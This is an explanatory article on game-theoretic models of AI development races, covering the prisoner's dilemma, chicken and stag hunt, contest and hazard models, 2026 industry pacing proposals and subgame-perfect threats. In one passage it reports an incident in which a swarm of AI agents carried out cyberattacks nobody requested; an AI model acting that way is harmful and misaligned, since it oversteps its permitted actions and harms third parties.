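# Subgame-perfect equilibrium in repeated models of AI development races

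## An AI race as a game played year after year

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that no participant would gain by abandoning, whatever has happened so far. Economists and political scientists apply the concept to the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence because the competitors choose repeatedly. A company that holds a model back for safety work this year will see what its rivals did in the meantime and can choose differently next year.

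The players in such a model are either firms or states. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising companies and say their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries and assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. The prize in their model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The real race has more than two participants, but two are enough to show the reasoning.

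Each player chooses a pace of development. Abraham and colleagues give each country a "baseline" option and an "accelerated" one, which moves resources away from reducing risk. The simplest yearly version has the same two options, racing (developing at full speed) and restraint (holding back for safety). Restraint need not mean stopping, since a developer can keep training models and still take the time to test each one properly before moving to the next.

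### One year of the race

Each year, two developers, A and B, choose at the same time, neither knowing what the other will choose. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A payoff is one number for everything a developer cares about that year: its revenue, its position against the rival, and its share of the danger from hasty development. The payoffs here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Game theorists call a single year's choices and payoffs, taken on their own, the stage game.

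A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the others do. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing, so A's best response is to race. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, so A's best response is still to race. The payoffs are symmetric, so racing is also B's best response to either choice by A.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In a single year, each developer's strategy is one choice, to race or to restrain, so there are four pairs of choices to check. If both restrain, either developer can move from 3 to 5 by racing, so that pair is not an equilibrium. If only one races, the other can move from 0 to 1 by racing too, which rules out two more pairs. If both race, a developer who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the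 stage game, even though both developers would get 3 instead of 1 if they both restrained.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Abraham and colleagues find that their two-country race has the same structure whenever the expected gain from getting ahead is larger than the shared cost of a riskier AGI. If the shared cost is larger, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

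### From one year to many

In a one-year model, B cannot respond to what A did. Fudenberg and Koh classify an early formal treatment of AI races, the 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as a game in which firms decide once and for all. Abraham and colleagues also begin with a single decision, but then criticize this approach because progress towards AGI is likely to be incremental, and countries and firms keep revising their plans as they learn more.

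Developers do react to one another, sometimes by becoming more cautious. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own first one in September 2023. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, when Anthropic later promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would do so too. This sequence does not prove that one company's move caused the other's, but a model with one simultaneous decision cannot represent that possibility.

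Threats and reputations also work only if the game continues for another year. If A warns B that it will race as soon as B does, the warning gives B no reason to hold back in a game that ends before A can respond. A record of restraint helps a developer only if others will consider it in a later choice.

A history is the record of everything all players have done up to a given date. In the example, there are four possible histories after one year, one for each cell of the table. There are 16 after two years and more than a million after ten. A strategy is a full plan that specifies what a player does after every possible history, including histories the player never expects to see. In a three-year race, a strategy needs one instruction for the first year, four for the second and 16 for the third. Each of these 21 instructions can be "race" or "restrain", so each player has 2²¹ possible strategies,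 a little over two million.

Most of those two million strategies are of no interest, and the useful ones can be stated briefly. "Always race" and "always restrain" ignore the history. A developer could also restrain in the first year and, every year after that, copy what its rival did the year before. The grim trigger is a harsher strategy, in which a developer restrains until anyone races and then races for ever.

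To compare strategies, a player has to add up payoffs that arrive in different years. The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight a player gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. It lies between 0 and 1. A payoff two years away gets the weight δ², one three years away δ³, and so on. Three a year for ever is then worth

V = 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + …

Everything after the first term is the same stream starting one year later, so it is worth δV. That gives V = 3 + δV, and so V = 3/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9 the total is 30, and about 19.5 of that comes from the first ten years. With δ = 0.5 the total is 6. Likewise, a stream of 1 a year is worth 1/(1−δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9.

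The discount factor δ combines patience with the chance that the race continues. Suppose a developer values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's and sees a 5 per cent chance that the race will be over by then, with no payoffs afterwards. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. Abraham and colleagues include only the chance that the race continues. In their repeated game, each country weights the value of carrying on by *p*, the fixed probability that nobody develops AGI in the current round. Their game also ends with a prize, whereas the running example ends with no further payoffs.

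Repeating the game can change the outcome of the one-year example. If δ is still 0.9 and B follows the grim trigger, A collects 30 by restraining every year. If A races at once, it gets 5 in the first year and at most 1 a year after that, because B then races forever. The later payoffs are worth at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 today, so the total is at most 14. Waiting a few years before racing does not help, because A would still give up 30 for at most 14 when it began to race. A's best response is therefore to restrain. The same is true for B if A follows the grim trigger, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which nobody ever races.

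Always racing on both sides is still a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, because if B always races, A gets 10 by racing every year and nothing by restraining. Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. The figure of 14 also assumes that B would race forever after one breach, even though this would lower B's own payoff. The analysis of subgames, the parts of the game that remain after each history, is meant to settle whether a player would carry out such a threat.

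### The argument over pacing in 2026

Anthropic rewrote a real plan of this kind in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The required safeguards did not depend on what other developers did.

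Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from a more demanding list of measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and attributes the change to a "collective action problem." It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

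An appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties some of the company's conduct to that of its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do this only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so but does not promise to delay. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors.

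Anthropic's old promise resembled the strategy "always restrain". In the example, a rival's best response to that strategy is to race every year and collect 5 each time. The appendix is closer to restraining on condition that others do, but the match is only approximate. Anthropic justified the change by the risk to the whole world, not by its own payoff, and the appendix includes no punishment for a competitor that drops its safeguards. Anthropic also concedes there that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

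On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Reuters reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the tools to be available if needed, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no lab could risk starting one alone.

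In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the advance of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. His plan has three steps, which need different numbers of players. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, which gives outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether a company keeps its promises. The second requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support to be legal. The third requires governments, including authoritarian ones, to coordinate.

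Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Devor, citing Bloomberg News, reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Altman also told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate.

That worry is the standard reply to any call for restraint, and it is older than Amodei's essay. *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a March 2026 article on government brakes by the economist Tyler Cowen (2026), appeared under the line "Unfortunately, our enemies won't." Fudenberg and Koh find versions of the argument in the investor Marc Andreessen's writing from 2023 and in Leopold Aschenbrenner's from 2024. Alberto quotes Donald Trump's answer to the September proposal, "whoever wins AI wins".

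In the example, the reply is a claim that the rival's strategy is to race every year, whatever anyone else has done. If that is true, racing is the best response, because it yields 1 a year and restraint yields 0. But a year in which everybody races is poor evidence of that strategy, because a rival that began with restraint and retaliated after somebody raced would also be racing. The two strategies call for different policies, and only a model with more than one year can represent the difference.

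Amodei (2026) accepts part of the reply. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law could change the stage game directly, for instance by imposing a fine large enough that racing alone for a payoff of 5 is no longer worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh ask the harder question of when self-interested firms would slow to a safe pace without any government intervention. They recall Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that rivals can restrain each other when both want to avoid the same bad outcome.

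## How one year's payoffs and best responses are computed

To describe a particular race, a modeller has to replace the invented payoffs of the running example with ones calculated from what each developer gains and risks. How the calculation accounts for danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game.

### What goes into a payoff

Models of AI races draw on four parts. A developer earns profit from the products it already sells. It has some chance of winning a final prize, such as a dominant market position or, for a state, military supremacy. It pays for chips, electricity and staff. It also faces an expected loss from disaster, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm the developer itself would suffer. Written out:

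payoff = current profit + (chance of winning × prize) − cost of effort − (chance of disaster × harm)

Suppose a developer earns 10 from current products and spends 20 on development. This gives it an even chance of a prize worth 100, and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost it 200. Its expected payoff is 10 + 50 − 20 − 10 = 30. If it spends 10 more, its chance of winning rises to 65 per cent and the chance of disaster to 8 per cent. The expected payoff is then 10 + 65 − 30 − 16 = 29, so the extra spending is not worth it. A developer that ignored the disaster would spend the extra 10, because its payoff would appear to rise from 40 to 45.

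The harm in this sum is only the developer's own. Losses to customers, rivals and bystanders count only if something makes the developer bear them. Few models use all four parts. If a disaster would destroy everything the developer has, a modeller can multiply the rest of the sum by the chance of survival instead of subtracting a loss.

### Choosing a level of effort

Developers can also choose any level of effort between none and full speed. Economists often model this as a contest in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If A spends x and B spends y, A wins with probability x/(x+y). Leaving out current profit and disaster for the moment, A's payoff is

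Vx/(x+y) − x

where V now stands for the value of the prize. A should keep spending as long as one more unit brings in more than one unit of expected prize. The return on the next unit is the derivative of the first term, Vy/(x+y)². Setting this equal to 1 and solving for x gives A's best response:

x = √(Vy) − y

In equilibrium, both developers play best responses. Because the game is symmetric, they spend the same amount, so 2x = √(Vx) and x = V/4. For a prize of 100, each spends 25 and wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25.

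Both would do better by spending less. If each spent 10, each would still win half the time and would earn 40. But if B spends 10, A's best response is √1000 − 10, or about 21.6. A then wins about 68 per cent of the time and earns about 46.8, while B's payoff falls to 21.6. B's best response to 21.6 is about 24.9, and A's best response to that is almost exactly 25. As with mutual restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement to spend 10, and a few rounds of best responses bring both close to 25.

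A's best response is highest when B spends 25 and is almost flat near that point, so a small cut by B barely changes what A spends. If B cuts its spending from 25 to 24, A still spends 24.99. Even if B cuts to 10, A spends 21.6.

Danger lowers equilibrium spending, but by less than the developers would like. Suppose each unit either developer spends adds an expected loss of 0.25 to both. A now stops when the next unit returns 1.25, and equilibrium spending falls from 25 to 20. Each developer ignores the harm its spending does to the other. If both counted it, each would stop at about 16.7. The danger from B's spending has no effect on A's best response, because A suffers that loss whatever it does.

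### How shared danger changes the game

The same reasoning applies to the simple choice between racing and restraint. If racing is more dangerous than the developers assumed when they arrived at the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, each developer that races adds an expected loss of m to both payoffs, so each developer loses 2m if both race.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −m, 5−m |
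| **A races** | 5−m, −m | 1−2m, 1−2m |

If B restrains, A gets 5 − m from racing and 3 from restraining, so racing is better for A only when m is below 2. If B races, A gets 1 − 2m from racing and −m from restraining, so racing is better for A only when m is below 1.

When m is below 1, racing pays in both cases and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

When m is between 1 and 2, the game becomes chicken, in which each player wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, illustrate chicken with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. In two equilibria, one developer races and the other holds back, and each developer prefers to be the racer. In a third, each developer races with some probability. At m = 1.5 that probability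 is one half, so a quarter of the time both race and both get −2.

When m is above 2, restraint is the best response to either choice, so the danger alone is enough to stop the race. Some authors call this game harmony.

If a second racer adds no risk, for instance because the danger depends only on how far the leading developer has got, mutual racing gives each player a payoff of 1 − m. Racing against a racer is then always better than restraint, which gives −m. Racing against a restrained rival is still better than restraint only when m is below 2. When m is above 2, the game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each player's best response is to do what the other does. The name comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

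| Game | Best response to restraint | Best response to racing | Equilibria without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Both race |
| Chicken | Race | Restrain | One races, the other restrains |
| Stag hunt | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| Harmony | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

In a stag hunt, each developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to restrain. With the payoffs above, A should restrain if it thinks B will restrain with probability above 1/(m−1). This threshold falls as the danger grows, from 50 per cent at m = 3 to 10 per cent at m = 11.

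### Which game is the AI race?

Many participants in the debate take the prisoner's dilemma for granted. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, applies it to both companies and the rivalry between the United States and China. According to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that it might forfeit the American lead to China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. The economy would grow most if both cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

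The strongest argument for this view is that a danger everyone shares gives no one a private reason to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the first side to reach AGI gains decisive dominance. Both sides face the same catastrophe, so it cancels out when each compares moving now with waiting, and each chooses based on its fear of coming second. In the running example, m also cancels when B is already racing and a second racer adds no risk. It does not cancel when B restrains, because A could then avoid the danger altogether by restraining too.

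*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) defends the stag hunt model, which it calls a trust dilemma. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The assumption used to justify racing also makes racing more dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack a project that threatened their nuclear deterrent, very rapid progress would make an ASI harder to control, and the few people in charge of the ASI could overpower their own country's institutions. If these dangers are large enough, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

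The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. On the reading that matches the paper's text, a lone defector gets 2 and the player it betrays gets 0. With these numbers, cooperating has the higher expected payoff for a state that thinks the chance of the other cooperating is above one in nine. The paper therefore holds that verification of a treaty need not be perfect. It also gives an example in which a state still races. The United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds.

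*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates when an AI race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from losing control of the AI, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A developer that builds alone expects (1−q)W − qD, which is positive only if q is below W/(W+D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below that threshold and a stag hunt when q is above it. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The essay quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. In this model, the threshold is 50 per cent or higher only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

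The crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival, because a developer whose rival holds back is in no danger of losing. But how bad losing is does affect how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. With q = 20 per cent and D = 9W, which is well inside the stag hunt, a developer should hold back if it puts that chance above 44 per cent when losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also quoted in the essay, objects that any arms control agreement would be very unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. That can be true in a stag hunt, and it makes inspection more important than punishment.

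Other authors doubt that the danger stays the same when a second developer joins. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and makes developers less able to stop when an evaluation finds a problem, so evaluations lose much of their value. If so, a second racer adds risk, and the game moves towards chicken or harmony.

Another reason Babic and Wong favour the stag hunt is that one country's use of an AI model does not prevent another from using it. This is a good argument about trade in existing models. It is weaker against people who expect the first superintelligence to settle who dominates the world, since two rivals cannot both dominate.

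Mutual restraint may not be the better outcome in a single year. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely. Game theorists call this deadlock, because both players race and both prefer that to mutual restraint. The dilemma appears only when risk accumulates. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is better for both once the accumulated risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

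Different decisions may call for different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### Models that calculate the payoffs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the technical report behind the 2016 paper, models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

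Suppose none of the n teams knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is enmity. But the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, also rises by ε. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding a third team raises it to 67 per cent, while halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to zero. If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team with a narrow lead has to take risks to keep it.

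In that model a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove this limit. Two states either pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C, which can be larger than 1. W measures the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state's expected payoff is

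(chance of winning) × [s − (1−s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1−W) − (1−s′)C]

where s is its own safety level and s′ its rival's. Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence (0.1 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use). If C is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does. A smaller winner's advantage or more technical uncertainty lowers both thresholds.

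Best responses also depend on whether the two states are equally capable. When the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability and C = 2, it pauses whatever its rival does, and the trailing state races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion".

A pause in this model is milder than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues discuss. A state that pauses still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning against an equal that races, and if both pause, one of them eventually wins safely. Their result therefore supports slow and careful development more directly than it supports a ban.

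The number of competitors also affects how much danger they accept. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris 2026). The loss from catastrophe therefore cancels when a firm compares racing with staying out, as it does in the argument for pre-emption. Extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because they have more to spend on both speed and safety, but make it more dangerous when there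 are many.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the speed of a race comes from the prize and how much from sharing the danger. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. They keep that share for the whole period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab's payoff is

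(chance that no disaster happens) × (discount for delay) × (prize × chance of winning + value of the firm)

A lab that takes one more month loses 0.25 per cent of its payoff to discounting and 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning the prize. The delay also reduces the hazard, but the lab counts only the third that comes from its own research. The month is therefore worthwhile to the lab only if it cuts the whole industry's accumulated hazard by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. Gan divides the 8.3 into 0.25 for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard that each lab ignores and 7.5 for the contest. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, the month needs to cut the hazard by only 0.25 per cent, because no lab's odds of winning change when all slow down together.

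| | Hazard cut needed per month of delay | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of the uncounted hazard multiply each other.

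These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research. He then chooses the contest strength that makes that choice an equilibrium, so the 7.5 per cent is the part that the other two causes don't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race.

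Gan and the Chicago economists differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm credibly commits to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's calibration, a small cut by one lab has no effect on its rivals, much as in the contest with a prize of 100. If one lab drops to 0.06 per cent, its rivals drop only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

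Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would still be 53.6 per cent. A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Once all three labs were at 0.06 per cent, each would gain by speeding up again, and the others could not respond, because in this model each lab chooses its research share only once.

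## What a subgame is and why threats must be credible

If labs can respond to a broken pledge on speed, which Gan's model does not allow, a developer can back the pledge with a threat. The threat deters a rival only if the rival believes it. Rivals often have good reason to doubt a threat, because carrying it out usually hurts the threatener too, and by then the breach has happened. Game theorists test a threat by going to the point where the player would have to act on it and working out whether acting would still be in the player's interest. To do this, they need to divide the game into subgames.

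### Counting subgames

A subgame is the rest of the game from some point on, once everyone knows what has happened so far. In a repeated game, each history leads to its own subgame, which consists of a year and everything that may follow it. A single year on its own is just the stage game, though people sometimes call it a subgame.

In the running example, the whole race is one subgame, which begins in the first year. That year can end in four ways, so four subgames begin in the second year. Another 16 begin in the third year, 64 in the fourth and 256 in the fifth, for a total of 341 in the first five years. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* draws the full tree for a prisoner's dilemma played twice and finds four "proper" subgames, meaning all subgames except the whole game.

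The exact definition depends on what the players know. Game theorists draw a game as a tree of decision points. Points that a player cannot tell apart when choosing form an information set. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) defines the part of the tree after a given point as a subgame if no information set lies partly inside it and partly outside. In the running example, subgames therefore begin only between years, when both choices are public. Within a year, B chooses without knowing whether A has decided to race or restrain, so B's information set covers both cases and no subgame can begin at either.

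The 64 subgames of the fourth year offer the same choices and the same future payoffs. They differ only in what each developer has already earned, and adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change its preferences. But a strategy can prescribe different behaviour in each subgame. Under the grim trigger, a developer restrains only in the subgame that follows three years of mutual restraint and races in the other 63.

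### The embargo that nobody would impose

A Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that a player would carry out its threats. In a one-year version of the example, A moves first and B sees what A has done. If A holds back, each gets 3. If A races, B can accept it or impose an embargo, for instance on the chips that A needs. If B accepts, A gets 5 and B gets 1. If B imposes an embargo, each gets 0.

| | B plans to accept | B plans to embargo |
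|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for A to hold back and for B to plan an embargo if A races. Racing would reduce A's payoff from 3 to 0. B gets 3 whatever it plans, because A holds back and B never has to act. The embargo doesn't need to be certain to deter A. If A believes its chance is at least 40 per cent, racing gives A an expected payoff of at most 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is no better than holding back.

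Now suppose A races anyway. B can no longer get 3. It can accept and get 1, or impose the embargo and get 0, so it accepts. A can work this out in advance, so it races.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The embargo game has two subgames, the whole game and B's decision after A has raced. B's threat fails in the second, where B does better by accepting. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is that A races and B accepts, which gives B a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it hoped for.

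A harsher embargo would not make B's threat credible, because credibility depends on B's own payoff from carrying it out. Even if the embargo reduced A's payoff by 50 instead of 5, B would still prefer the 1 it gets without an embargo to the 0 it gets with one. Suppose instead that B spends 1 beforehand on alternative suppliers and markets, and that this raises its payoff under an embargo from 0 to 2, before subtracting the 1. B has spent that money whatever happens next, so if A races, B compares 2 with 1 and imposes the embargo. Expecting this, A holds back, and B ends up with 3 − 1 = 2, twice what it gets without the preparation. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, makes the same point about sinking costs early with nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement.

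B could also bind itself, for example with a law that makes it lose more than 1 by backing down. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects advanced AI to change who can make such commitments. AI systems that can modify themselves, or verify parts of one another's internal workings, may be able to make commitments that people and governments cannot. That would make some agreements easier to keep, but it could also start a race to commit first. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver benefits from throwing out the steering wheel before the other does, provided the other can see it.

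### Selten's definition

The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, in a paper on competition between a few firms whose customers react slowly to price changes. In *Reinhard Selten*, his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls that he had run experiments on such a market and found the full model too hard to analyse. He solved a simplified version and found a natural equilibrium, but the game had many others, so he defined subgame perfection to describe what set his solution apart. He did not suspect that people would later cite the paper almost exclusively for that definition. When Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi, Karl-Göran Mäler called the threats that Selten had ruled out "empty" in his *Award ceremony speech*.

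Selten soon saw that the definition allowed some unreasonable equilibria. It can exclude a threat only if a subgame begins where the threatener has to act. If B had to choose its response without seeing whether A had raced, the embargo game's only subgame would be the game itself, and the definition would not exclude the empty threat. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he judged his earlier use of "perfect" premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and proposed a stricter one.

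The stricter test assumes that every player makes mistakes with some tiny probability, so play occasionally reaches every part of the game. Suppose A means to hold back but races by accident one time in a hundred. B then expects a payoff of 2.97 if it plans an embargo and 2.98 if it plans to accept. This small difference is enough to make B drop the threat, whether or not it can see A's choice.

Other critics object to subgame perfection's assumption that players will behave rationally after any history, even one that only irrational behaviour could have produced. Van Damme reviews the dispute. Philip Reny argued that once a player has made a clearly irrational move, the others can no longer take its rationality for granted. Robert Aumann disagreed and proved that, in games where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, common knowledge of rationality leads to the solution found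 by reasoning backwards from the end. The objection hardly matters in the embargo game, because B moves last and does not need to predict A. It matters more in a long race, where a developer whose rival has raced for three years against its own interest may reasonably doubt that the fourth year will be different.

### Checking one departure at a time

Checking directly for subgame perfection means comparing every strategy with every alternative in every subgame, and a race with no fixed end has infinitely many strategies and subgames. The one-shot deviation principle simplifies the check. Under this principle, a set of strategies is subgame-perfect if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by departing from its strategy once and then following it again. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits the mathematician David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for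 decisions by a single person. It carries over to games because, once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a single-person decision problem.

If a one-shot deviation is profitable in some subgame, the strategies are not an equilibrium there, which proves one half of the principle. For the other half, suppose a developer has a profitable plan that departs from its strategy in several different years. If the last departure raises the developer's payoff from that year on, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. If it doesn't, cancelling it leaves a plan that is at least as profitable and has one departure fewer. Repeating this step either finds a last departure that is profitable or leaves only the first one, which must be profitable because the plan as a whole still is.

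The argument needs a last departure, so it does not cover a plan that departs forever. LSE's *Summary of Lecture 2* gives a version of the same proof and an example of what can go wrong. A person chooses *a* or *b* infinitely many times. She gets 1 if she chooses *a* infinitely many times, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* is a bad strategy, but switching to *a* any finite number of times gains her nothing.

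Discounting removes the problem because it makes distant payoffs count for very little. Suppose δ = 0.9 in the running example, where a year's payoff is never below 0 or above 5, and an endless series of departures gains a developer 1 in total. Payoffs from 44 years ahead onwards are worth at most 0.9⁴⁴ × 50 today, or a little under 0.5. The developer can therefore return to its original strategy after 44 years and keep more than half of the gain. The earlier argument then applies, because the number of departures is finite.

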